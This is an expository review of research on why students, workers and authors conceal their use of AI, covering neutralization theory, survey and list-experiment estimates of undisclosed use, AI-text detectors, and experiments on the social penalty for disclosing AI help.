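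Following the same people over time can help, since a cause should come before its effect. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, used data on young people from age 12 to 16 from a gang-prevention program. They found four stable groups. Those who accepted more excuses also committed more offenses, and the two followed parallel paths over the years. In further modeling, they found an effect of excuses on delinquency. This is some of the better evidence for Sykes and Matza's claim that excuses come before offenses. But a stable trait behind both could also produce parallel paths, and when neither excuses nor offending changes much, it is hard to tell which changed first. Topalli and colleagues argue for treating the acceptance of excuses more as a lasting difference between individuals than as something offenders do in the moment.

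*From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (Zhang, 2026) followed students' AI use over time, surveying 524 Chinese undergraduates four times between June 2024 and December 2025, but it treated moral disengagement as a possible *result* of using AI. In an exploratory analysis, finding AI useful predicted less disengagement, by way of use and habit, which is the opposite of what one might expect if habit made people less sensitive to the ethics of using AI. In Theoharakis and colleagues' survey, habit and disengagement were positively correlated (0.59). The samples were very different (Zhang's consisted almost entirely of women in the humanities and social sciences), so either pattern may be specific to its sample. Zhang's outcomes were dependence and disengagement rather than rule-breaking, so the study can't show whether excuses come before broken rules.

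### Changing people's excuses

A more direct test is to weaken people's excuses and see whether their conduct improves. Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, tried this with passwords. They trained 87 of the 98 employees at one office of a multinational company. All 87 learned about the company's password policy and how to create strong, memorable passwords. For 66 of them, the trainer also rebutted common excuses, such as having no time to think of a good password.

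Afterwards these employees accepted five of the eight excuses less than the control group did, and they were more inclined to use strong passwords. The extra training accounted for 4% to 9% of the variance in acceptance of each of those five excuses and about 10% of the variance in intentions. These are roughly medium effects by the usual convention, which treats 6% as medium and 14% as large. Three weeks later the improvement still held among the 20 who answered a follow-up survey. Siponen and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which brief written rebuttals reduced people's intention to violate a policy.

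Excuses and intentions improved together, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the excuses lead to the rule-breaking. Employees picked sessions that suited their calendars, so the groups weren't random, and the researchers measured what people said about their passwords, not the passwords themselves. The trainer had also just told the employees which excuses were bad, so most could work out which answers were expected. Only the group that heard the rebuttals saw a demonstration of how weak passwords could harm the company and themselves. They may have resolved to do better because they were worried.

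In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) tested a warning rather than a rebuttal. In spring 2023, they asked 170 students how likely they were to submit ready-made ChatGPT text and how morally acceptable they found it. Ninety then read a message, based on a real university warning, about fraud, unreliable sources and the likelihood of detection. The other 80 had to explain step by step how ChatGPT works, which they hoped would reduce the students' overconfidence. Neither exercise changed students' moral judgments or their willingness to submit the text. Unexpectedly, the warning made students feel they understood ChatGPT better.

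A supporter of neutralization theory could have predicted this failure, because someone who already accepts the rule learns little from hearing it again, and the message didn't address any of the excuses. But some students may have just repeated their first ratings, since they gave the second ones soon after.

### Principles and confusion

Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024), in *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*, think that many students weigh honesty against other things they really value, rather than using excuses to quiet their consciences, as we have assumed of rule-breakers so far. A student whose relative goes into the hospital on the night an assignment is due may decide that she has a right to cheat, and would say the same of anyone else in her position.

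Waltzer and colleagues interviewed 60 American undergraduates about the last thing they had done that might count as academic misconduct. Looking back, 68% judged it wrong, but only 42% said they had thought so at the time. The researchers asked 32 of the students about responsibility, and 28 accepted at least part of it. They count this as evidence against neutralization, since people who excuse themselves should become more lenient about the act.

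They then gave written versions of the 60 cases to 60 other students. If the cheaters had been making excuses for themselves, outsiders should have judged them more severely, but the outsiders were slightly more lenient. However, the outsiders reached the same verdict as the cheater only 59% of the time, compared with about 56% if each group had called 68% of the acts wrong at random. People who apply the same principles to the same facts should agree more often than that, although the outsiders had only a short summary. In a third study, Waltzer and colleagues varied the circumstances in the stories to see whether readers' judgments changed, and concluded that the reasons people give guide their judgments.

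The interviews are good evidence against the idea that people invent excuses afterwards and then live comfortably with them. They are much weaker evidence against Sykes and Matza's neutralization theory, which only requires an excuse to work at the time of the offense. Fewer than half of the students remembered thinking at the time that the act was wrong, which is roughly what the theory predicts. It's also more respectable to tell a researcher that you regret cheating than that you don't. And since the journal received the paper in February 2023, nearly all of these acts must predate students' use of ChatGPT.

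Some of the students may not have known they were cheating. Only 48% said they had seen the act as cheating at the time, while 75% saw it that way when interviewed. Confusion is even more likely with AI. *Motivational and psychological variables related to unethical uses of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that students recognize blatant misuse of AI but may misunderstand subtler kinds. A review, *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), notes that students who don't declare AI use may be unsure what they have to report rather than defying the rule.

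The survey evidence on unclear rules is mixed. Nguyen and Duong (2026), in *Perceived factors associated with self-reported AI-assisted academic cheating among undergraduate students*, surveyed 863 students in Vietnam and found more cheating among those who perceived more ethical ambiguity, easier technology and bigger gaps in their institution's rules. They combined all three into one factor (standardized coefficient 0.228), so ease of use could explain much of the link. In Yang's survey, unclear rules had no link with misconduct once the analysis included excuses and peers' behavior.

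A student who says "the rules were unclear" may be confused or may be making an excuse, and it is hard to tell which from a questionnaire. Miranda and colleagues counted this complaint as moral disengagement, while Nguyen and Duong treated it as a feature of the student's situation. Both teams therefore assumed part of what their surveys might have tested.

### Fear of the consequences

Other students may not object to the rule but weigh whether breaking it is worth the risk. In *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla compared excuses with deterrents among 413 business students in India. Every kind of excuse they measured was associated with a stronger intention to misuse ChatGPT. Severe formal penalties, the certainty of feeling ashamed and moral beliefs were associated with a weaker intention, but excuses had the greater effect overall.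 Men relied on excuses more than women did and responded less to deterrents.

That ranking doesn't show that universities should argue with students instead of punishing them. In Yang's survey too, excuses predicted misconduct, while perceived risk did not. But both the students who reported misconduct and those who reported none rated the risk above 4 out of 5 on average. If nearly everyone thinks the risk is high, a survey can't show what they would do if they thought it was low.

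Ortiz-Bonnin and Blahopoulou's *Chat or Cheat?* gives risk a much larger role. Among 468 undergraduates, it found no direct relationship between how dishonest a student considered cheating and how much that student used ChatGPT. Students who took dishonesty seriously tended to see ChatGPT as risky, which explained why they used it less. The paper concludes that students weigh risks against rewards. But the risks included dependence on the tool and wrong information as well as penalties, and the study measured any use of ChatGPT, much of it presumably allowed. A student who avoids ChatGPT because it gets facts wrong isn't being deterred from cheating. Ethical beliefs also mattered, if only by making the tool look riskier.

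Theoharakis and colleagues found that disengagement was less strongly associated with misconduct among students who thought their school enforced its AI policy effectively. A clear policy made no such difference unless students also thought it was enforced effectively. Perhaps students who expect enforcement still believe their excuses but find it too risky to act on them.

### What evidence would settle it?

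Better evidence would compare students' attitudes with records of what they did. Before the first assignment of term and after each later one, researchers could ask students how far they accept excuses for using AI, then check the answers against chat logs and the editing history of each essay. If a student's acceptance of excuses rises before her first AI-written essay, that favors Sykes and Matza, while a rise only afterwards suggests rationalization. Comparing each student with her own earlier answers would also control for stable personality, but not for exam-week pressure, which could increase excuses and AI use at the same time.

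An experiment could also control for pressure. In a large course, researchers could randomly assign some seminar groups to discuss and answer the common excuses, some to study worked examples of what the rule allows, and some to be told that one student in five will have to explain their essay in person. The remaining groups would get no extra instruction. If excuses free people to break the rule, discussing them should reduce AI-written essays even among students who think they won't be caught. If the excuses only come afterwards, the discussion should make students feel guiltier without reducing the number of AI-written essays. Worked examples should help most if students are confused about the rule, and the prospect of an interview should help most if they are weighing the risk of getting caught.

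Students who reason from principle are harder to identify because they may sound exactly like students who are making excuses. One way to tell them apart would be to ask students, before they have an essay to write, whether it is acceptable for another student with a given deadline and a dull assignment to use AI without disclosing it. A principled student should give the same answer when she later faces that deadline and assignment herself.

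## How much AI use goes undisclosed?

Nobody can count undisclosed AI use directly, because the people who know about it have chosen not to say, so estimates vary widely. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) point out in *Underreporting of AI use* that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points.

Some of that spread comes from people hiding their use, and some from surveys that count different things. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem has used AI, but few teachers would expect her to report it. A student who submits a chatbot's essay and signs a statement that she wrote it has broken both the do-it-yourself rule and the disclosure rule. A student who was allowed to use AI if he declared it, but left the declaration blank, has broken only the disclosure rule. All three would honestly answer yes to "Do you use AI?", but the student who had permission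 may answer no to "Have you cheated with AI?"

Students who hide their AI use from teachers may still admit it in an anonymous survey, but the survey will undercount it if they hide it from researchers too. Researchers have tried to get around this in three main ways. They ask people about their peers, design questions so that the answers don't reveal whether a given person used AI, or compare finished texts with what the writers declared.

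### Asking about oneself and about others

Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the figure for their peers was about 90%. The researchers asked about peers because someone who is embarrassed to admit a habit may be candid about a friend's. When they asked other students to explain the gap, most said that people don't want to admit to using AI. The researchers concluded that the gap came largely from *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. In a 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas put the true figure near 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops in his own classroom.

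The follow-up survey is weaker evidence than it seems. Students don't know how much strangers use AI or why those strangers answered a survey as they did. If they overestimate how many of their peers use AI, they will naturally conclude that the 60% figure is wrong and that people lied.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students in September 2026 for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*. The gaps between what students said they did and what they thought their peers did were bigger for more questionable uses of AI. According to Dartmouth (2026), which funded the work, 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers did. For using AI to find answers to problem sets, the figures were 11% and 49%.

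Dartmouth interprets its gap in nearly the opposite way. It recommends that colleges tell students what their peers report, to relieve the pressure to keep up. That advice makes sense only if the self-reports are roughly right and students overestimate each other's AI use. If half of all students paste in AI text, publishing the 8% figure would mislead them.

The gap between students' own reported AI use and their estimates of their peers' use could also arise without anyone lying or misjudging their peers. According to a University of Chicago article about Ling and colleagues' study, the two figures should estimate the same quantity because every respondent is also somebody's peer. This holds if students estimate what share of their peers use AI, but Imas describes the question as being about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI and everyone knows it, everyone should say that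 a typical friend uses it, and the figure for peers would be 100%.

Dartmouth's figures have a similar problem, because the 50% is the share of students who think their peers paste in AI text, not an estimate of the share who do. Suppose that 8% of students do it and that each student knows the habits of eight classmates. The chance that none of the eight does it is 0.92^8, or about 51%. The other 49% of students would know at least one classmate who does, and could truthfully say that their peers paste in AI text. If students answered with the worst case they had seen, the survey would show almost exactly the gap it found.

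Wording alone doesn't easily explain the difference between how much people say they use AI and how much they say their peers do. Ling and colleagues also asked how often people used AI, and the typical answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for oneself was zero to one.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveyed students at Middlebury, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them to estimate the percentage of their peers who used AI, which makes the comparison with their own reported use fairer. On average, students thought that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% reported using it themselves at least occasionally, a gap of only 2.5 percentage points.

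However, the result depends on what counts as "regularly". Contractor and Reyes took it to mean using AI at least a few times a month. Across their whole sample, 83% of students used AI at least a few times a semester, but only 37% used it at least a few times a week. If the semester threshold counts as regular, students underestimate their peers' use by about 18 points. If the weekly threshold does, they overestimate it by about 28 points, nearly the gap that Ling and colleagues found.

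The gap between what students report about themselves and about their peers also depends on the kind of use. Contractor and Reyes cite figures from Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's separate survey of Dartmouth undergraduates. For explaining difficult concepts, which few people disapprove of, the figures were 66% for oneself and 72% for peers. For drafting essays, they were 17% and 63%. The larger gap for essays could mean that students hide the uses they are ashamed of. It could also mean that people overestimate how common AI-written essays are, because a classmate's AI-written essay makes a better story than a classmate's question about calculus. Comparing answers about oneself and others can't distinguish between these explanations.

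### Answering without confessing

A *list experiment* lets people report something embarrassing without revealing it. Suppose a researcher gives 100 students four harmless statements, such as "I have a part-time job", and asks only how many are true of them. The average answer is 1.8. She gives another 100 students, chosen at random, the same four statements plus "I have used AI to cheat", and their average is 2.0. Because the groups were random, the harmless statements should add about 1.8 in both. The extra 0.2 must come from the added statement, so about 20% of the students have cheated with AI. The researcher can't tell which students cheated, except for any who answer "five", because that means every statement is true of them.

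In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) asked undergraduates at a Vietnamese university how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. This was in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Students who saw four harmless statements agreed with 1.821 on average. Those who also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT agreed with 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated. When asked directly, 9.6% of the students with the shorter list said they had.

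Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools*, repeated the exercise with British students in August 2024 and got similar results, 21.9% from the list and 8.9% from the direct question. In both countries, the figure from the list is about two and a half times the direct one.

The agreement is partly luck, because list experiments are very imprecise. Answers vary mostly for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as who has a part-time job, which makes the small difference due to cheating hard to measure. Newton's 21.9% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 35%. Nguyen and Goto's margin is about as wide. When they split their sample, they estimated that 33% of older female students had cheated, 43 points more than newer female students, which implies an impossible rate of about minus 10% for the newer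 students.

Nguyen and Goto also asked whether students intended to cheat with ChatGPT in future. This time the two methods gave similar estimates, 21.6% from the list and 22.5% from the direct question. Students therefore seemed to conceal past cheating but not plans to cheat. Perhaps they thought admitting to past cheating was more likely to get them punished, though the margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could be due to chance.

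Techniques like this can also confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of ways to reduce this bias. Newton found such confusion in a pilot. As an attention check, he gave participants a list on which only the fifth statement could be true. The right answer was "one", the number of true statements, but many wrote "five". He reworded the instructions before the main survey.

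A bigger problem is that neither study defined cheating. In Newton's direct survey, another 9.4% said they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. One student with dyslexia had AI turn research notes into first drafts, then rewrote them, and called this cheating. Another student had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this wasn't cheating. Students who know they broke a rule may feel safer admitting it in a list experiment, but the method can't count those who think they followed the rules, such as the students who told Kim and colleagues that paraphrasing an AI essay made it their own.

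Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025), in *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, used a related technique called randomized response. In a simple version, each student secretly rolls a die, says "yes" if it shows a six, and otherwise answers truthfully. Any "yes" might come from the die, so it doesn't reveal what that student did. But the researcher knows that the die produces a "yes" one time in six. If 30% of students say yes, the estimated share whose true answer is yes is (0.30 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6), or 16%.

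The dice and the 30% are invented, but the 16% is real. Contractor and Reyes report Reiter and colleagues' estimate that 16% of students had used AI in an exam or assignment without indicating it, while 69% had used AI for university tasks at all. This study comes closer than the other surveys to measuring undisclosed use because its question was about undeclared AI use, not "cheating". The estimate would mean that nearly one in four AI users had failed to disclose their use at least once. Imas doubts that randomized response works well when people don't want to admit something even to themselves, which would make 16% too low.

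The largest of these surveys, which also used an indirect method, gives a lower number. Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. At least 9% of those who used AI had used it to cheat. Among daily users, the figure was 26%. In an interview with Kapoor, of the University of California, Berkeley, Chirikov said he considers the results conservative because students had to recognize that their use was not allowed, which they often find hard.

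Records of what students do don't depend on students reporting their AI use honestly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems had fallen by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative time hadn't changed among ten-year-olds, who presumably use chatbots less.

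ALEKS also runs placement tests, which decide which mathematics course a new college student may take. When students took these tests unsupervised, their time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems, but it didn't fall when they were supervised. If students had simply become faster at algebra, supervision should have made no difference. This is strong evidence that many students used AI on a test where their college expected their own work. Rismanchian and colleagues note that surveys of high-school students in the same period found little change in admitted cheating. The result doesn't show how many students used AI, because a few who paste in every problem could produce the same average as many who paste in an occasional one.

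### Comparing texts with declarations

Researchers can count AI declarations directly from published articles, but it is hard to estimate how many articles should have had one.

Many studies run the articles through a detector, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. The share it flags is not the share that AI wrote, because detectors miss some AI texts and wrongly flag some human ones. Let *p* be the true share of AI texts, *s* the share of AI texts that the detector catches, and *e* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total, *f*, is then

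*f* = *s* × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Suppose a detector flags 21% of texts, catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Then *p*, the share of texts written by AI, is (0.21 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 25%. In a batch of 1,000 texts, AI wrote about 253. The detector catches about 203 of those and wrongly flags about 7 of the 747 human texts, for a total of 210. The calculation with the die works the same way, except that the researcher knows how often a die shows a six, while a detector's error rates are estimates.

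If the detector in the example caught only half of AI texts, the answer would be 41% instead of 25%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the answer would be 21%. Error rates measured on one kind of writing may not apply to another. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) cites evidence that detectors often misclassify competent academic prose by non-native English speakers, so a journal with many such authors could seem to have more AI text than it does.

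*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applies the AI detector Pangram to 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes Pangram, then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any AI use.

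False positives hardly change that last figure. With the error rates from the example, about 20 of the 200 articles would have been written by humans, who had nothing to disclose. Leaving those out lowers the undisclosed share from 96.5% to about 96%.

A detector's false positives matter more when AI text is rare. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 open-access medical articles (2.7%) as containing AI-generated text. Only six of the 195 disclosed AI help with the writing. But if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 had nothing to disclose.

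The same study provides a rough check on how much the detector misses. Fifteen articles disclosed AI help, and the detector flagged only six of them. If it catches just 40% of AI-assisted articles and never flags a human one, the true share is closer to 7% than to 2.7%. Fifteen articles are too few to rely on, and authors who disclose AI use may have used it more lightly than those who don't. But the result shows that a good deal of light AI editing can go undetected even when the flag rate is low.

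Other researchers estimate AI use across thousands of articles without judging any single one. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Cokyasar tracked 31 such words in the abstracts of engineering articles and found that they appeared 82% more often from 2023 to 2025 than expected from earlier trends. Four equally formal words that models don't favor became less common, so engineers had not simply started writing more formally. Cokyasar says such counts can't prove the cause, but it is hard to think of a better explanation than AI.

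He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied a similar statistical method to 5.2 million abstracts and searched a smaller set of full articles for declarations of AI use. Of 75,172 articles published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimated that AI use was still about 40 times as common as its disclosure, which implies that around 17% of articles used AI.

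He and Bu found no disclosure from 39 of every 40 authors who used AI, but not all of them necessarily broke a rule. About 30% of the journals had no AI policy when He and Bu first checked. Some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or an online form, which readers never see, and He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections. Their method also can't distinguish a sentence that AI corrected from one it wrote. These problems would have to be enormous to account for the whole fortyfold gap between use and disclosure. Journals with a policy published about two-thirds of the articles that disclosed AI use, roughly their share of all the journals, which suggests that the policies did little to increase disclosure.

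How a publisher asks about AI use may make more difference. Cokyasar also examined the full text of 12,866 engineering articles and found that 3.7% of those from 2025 disclosed AI writing help, far more than He and Bu found. But four in five of these disclosures came from a single publisher. The other publishers together contributed only about 0.7 percentage points of the 3.7%, close to He and Bu's figure. Engineers who publish with one company are probably not much more honest than the rest, so something in that company's instructions or forms more likely explains the difference.

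Disclosure rates are much higher at two computer science conferences. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 64% of papers submitted to ICLR contained a disclosure statement, as did 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. EMNLP asks authors about AI use in a checklist, and ICLR told authors to disclose any use of an LLM. Computer scientists may also find AI use less embarrassing than doctors or journalists do.

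Disclosures can be inaccurate even when the disclosure rate is high. An identical statement that the LLM had only improved the language and had played no part in the science appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. That may be true of all 95 papers, but the authors evidently copied the statement, so it is weak evidence of what any of them did. An author who had an LLM design the experiments and then pasted in this statement would count as having disclosed AI use.

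### Counting concealment at work

Workplace surveys disagree even more than student surveys. In a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees said they hid their AI use. In Deloitte's UK survey of September 2026, almost one in ten said they used an AI tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of. Software vendors have published figures far higher than either.

Surveys that measure different behaviors could report very different figures for the same company. At a hypothetical company, 70 employees use AI at work. Ten of them use only the one AI tool the company has approved, and the other 60 use chatbots it has never approved. Forty of the 70 have at some point passed on AI-written text without mentioning it, and six use a tool the company has expressly banned. A survey of these 70 employees could report that 86% use unapproved AI, that 57% hide their AI use,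 or that 9% use a banned tool.

The three questions concern different rules. Using a banned tool breaks an employer's rule about software, even if the employee does it openly. Hiding AI use breaks a rule only if the employer requires disclosure, and many employers have never said they expect it. A tool may be "unapproved" only because nobody has decided whether to allow it. A company that sells software for controlling employees' use of AI has a commercial reason to prefer the broadest definition.

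The period covered also matters. A figure for people who have *ever* hidden AI use includes both someone who did it once in three years and someone who does it every day. The percentage also depends on the group it describes. The 40 employees who kept quiet are 57% of the company's AI users but only 40% of its staff.

A more useful survey would ask people whether AI wrote any of the last piece of work they handed in, whether the recipient expected to be told, and whether they told them. The answers would still depend on honesty, so the survey should use one of the indirect methods. But they would at least distinguish an employee who deceived a client from one who didn't think to mention a spell-checker.

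## Why do people hide AI use even where it is allowed?

Many of the students Adnin and colleagues surveyed kept quiet about AI use that their courses allowed, often because they feared others would judge them. Experiments suggest this fear is realistic, since people who admit to using AI often lose trust, credit or money (the *disclosure penalty*).

### The disclosure penalty

In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports the size of some of these drops. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even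 when people said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked its output.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty for disclosing AI use to a loss of legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from the proper way to do the work. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employer can't remove it just by requiring everyone to disclose.

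Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied judgments of competence and motivation in four experiments with 4,439 participants. Their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three experiments of this kind:

- 497 people said how others would see them if they used either an AI tool or a "dashboard" tool. They expected to seem lazier and less competent with the AI tool.
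- 1,203 people judged an employee who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI user as the laziest and least competent.
- 1,746 people took part in a hiring task. Those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

Any help makes it harder to tell how skilled someone is, but people evidently lose more respect for using AI than for using other help. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, this penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI.

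Patients may react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which counts against the idea that the penalty will disappear as older people retire.

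Some of the penalty for disclosing AI use may be reasonable. A good cover letter is evidence that an applicant can write, and it is weaker evidence if the applicant says AI wrote it. But this doesn't explain why people were trusted less after admitting only to AI proofreading, unless participants suspected them of using AI for more than that.

### Paying to punish AI users

People can express disapproval on a questionnaire for free. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would spend money to punish AI users. They first paid 143 people in the UK 20 pence per correct answer to count emoji in five grids. Most of them could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always right.

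Another 491 people then decided how much of these workers' earnings to destroy. Each had 40 pence to keep or spend, and every penny they spent destroyed five pence of a worker's £1 bonus. Each participant made 13 decisions, knowing that the researchers would carry out one at random. One decision concerned a worker who had no access to AI. The others concerned workers who had used AI on zero to five grids, according to either the researchers' records or the worker's own report. All the workers had counted every grid correctly.

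| Grids on which the worker used AI | Average share of bonus destroyed, use observed | Average share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants paid to punish workers for using AI that the researchers themselves had offered. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of a worker who had visibly used AI on every grid, at a cost to themselves of about 7 pence, though half of the participants destroyed 20% or less. They also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of the worker without access to AI, so AI use accounts for about 26 of the 36 percentage points.

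Participants punished workers slightly more when the workers said they had not used AI (11.5%) than when records showed they had not (9.7%). Niszczota and Grützner call this a credibility gap. Participants apparently suspected that some of the denials were lies, so honest workers were punished more too. The gap is under two percentage points, though, and the setting probably encouraged suspicion. Participants saw the denials alongside other workers' admissions, and the workers had to answer, whereas people can usually stay silent.

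### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested how people judge the sender of a message when they are told nothing about AI use. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job application. They told one group that Alex had written every word, another that AI had generated the whole message, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

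Readers who thought AI had written the message rated Alex far lower than readers who thought Alex had written it. The difference was 1.69 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Readers who were told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who thought Alex was the writer. In fact, ChatGPT had generated all the messages, with minimal editing by the researchers.

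The group that learned the message could be either gave ratings in between. Zhu and Molnar treat these ratings as a weighted average. If *p* is the probability that readers assign to AI authorship, then

uncertain rating = *p* × AI rating + (1 − *p*) × human rating.

On their standardized scale, the average ratings were 0.13, −0.94 and 0.39, which makes *p* just under 20%. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, since 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI once in that time may have written dozens of other messages without it, so 20% could be a fair guess about any one message. The readers who heard nothing about AI are harder to defend, because they didn't lower their ratings at all.

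The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how suspicious people are, but the difference may come from whether people are thinking about AI. Niszczota and Grützner's participants saw AI use mentioned in case after case. Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers had no reminder of it, and even a neutral reminder made other readers less generous. A person who volunteers "I didn't use AI" may therefore raise a doubt the reader didn't have. Saying nothing is usually safer than admitting or denying AI use, at least while readers remain as trusting as they were in 2024.

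### When does hiding pay?

A small model makes the choice clearer. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing AI use, *E* the cost of being exposed after hiding it, and *q* the chance of exposure. Someone who discloses pays *D* for certain. Someone who hides pays *E* with probability *q*, for an average cost of *qE*. Hiding therefore pays when

*qE* < *D*, or equivalently *q* < *D*/*E*.

Suppose the penalty for disclosing AI use, *D*, is 10 and the penalty for being caught hiding it, *E*, is 30. Hiding then carries a smaller average penalty than disclosing as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. At a 20% chance, the average penalty for hiding is 6, and at 50% it is 15.

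Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by a third party damages trust more than disclosing AI use does. The risk of exposure can therefore, in principle, make disclosure the better choice, but how high that risk must be depends on how much more damage exposure does. If both did the same damage, hiding would make sense even for someone who was nearly certain to get caught. If exposure does one and a half times as much damage as disclosure, hiding is the better choice until the chance of exposure reaches two in three.

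By Niszczota and Grützner's figures, a worker who used AI on all five grids would lose 32.3% of the bonus by admitting it and 11.5% by successfully denying it, so *D* is 20.8 percentage points. If participants treated an exposed liar like a worker whose full use they had observed, the liar would lose 35.8%, so *E* would be 24.3 points. On this rough estimate, a worker would keep more of the bonus on average by hiding AI use unless the chance of exposure was above 86%.

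That figure is probably too high, because the observed workers hadn't lied and people would be angrier at an exposed liar. But the threshold would fall to one in three only if participants destroyed about 74% of the liar's bonus, roughly twice the share they destroyed for full AI use.

In the model, a ban can also backfire. Suppose an employer punishes AI use with a penalty of 20, whether the worker confesses or gets caught. *D* rises from 10 to 30 and *E* from 30 to 50, so the threshold rises from 33% to 60%. A ban may persuade some workers not to use AI, but those who use it anyway have more reason to hide it, unless the employer also gets better at catching them.

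*Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* tests the model more directly by looking at what people do when honesty could count against them. In the study, 1,678 people completed a small paid job application. When they had to disclose AI use, far fewer visibly used AI, but some used it in ways that avoided detection. Human-resources professionals who didn't know about the AI rated these hidden users' applications the highest. As people learned about the trade-off between AI's benefits and others' disapproval, nearly twice as many chose hidden use. The applicants responded to the incentives as the model predicts, though the hidden users' high ratings may partly reflect their own skill, since people who can hide AI use well may also write well.

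The model leaves out conscience. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, adds the personal discomfort of staying silent, *b*, so that hiding AI use is the better choice only when *qE* + *b* < *D*. The study's own model predicts that larger teams will disclose more readily, because coauthors share the stigma of disclosure while each bears the full discomfort of silence. In the raw data, however, solo authors disclosed most often. This doesn't refute the model, because the data can't separate willingness to disclose from how much AI the authors used or how carefully they documented it.

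### Shame, fear and unclear rules

Most people who hide AI use presumably do so without any formal calculation. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues interviewed 19 American computing students. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens when others came near, and several felt like cheaters even in courses that allowed AI. One honors student didn't want a teacher to think of her as "one of *those* students".

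Hamilton and colleagues distinguish guilt from shame. Guilt is about an act ("I did something wrong") and tends to make people want to repair the harm. Shame is about the self ("I am wrong") and tends to make them withdraw. A student who felt only guilt might confess or do the next assignment alone. The students in these interviews mostly described using AI, feeling bad, resolving to stop and then using it again before the next deadline. Shame led them to hide their AI use more than to reduce it. One student, embarrassed about struggling, avoided the professor's office hours and asked AI for help instead.

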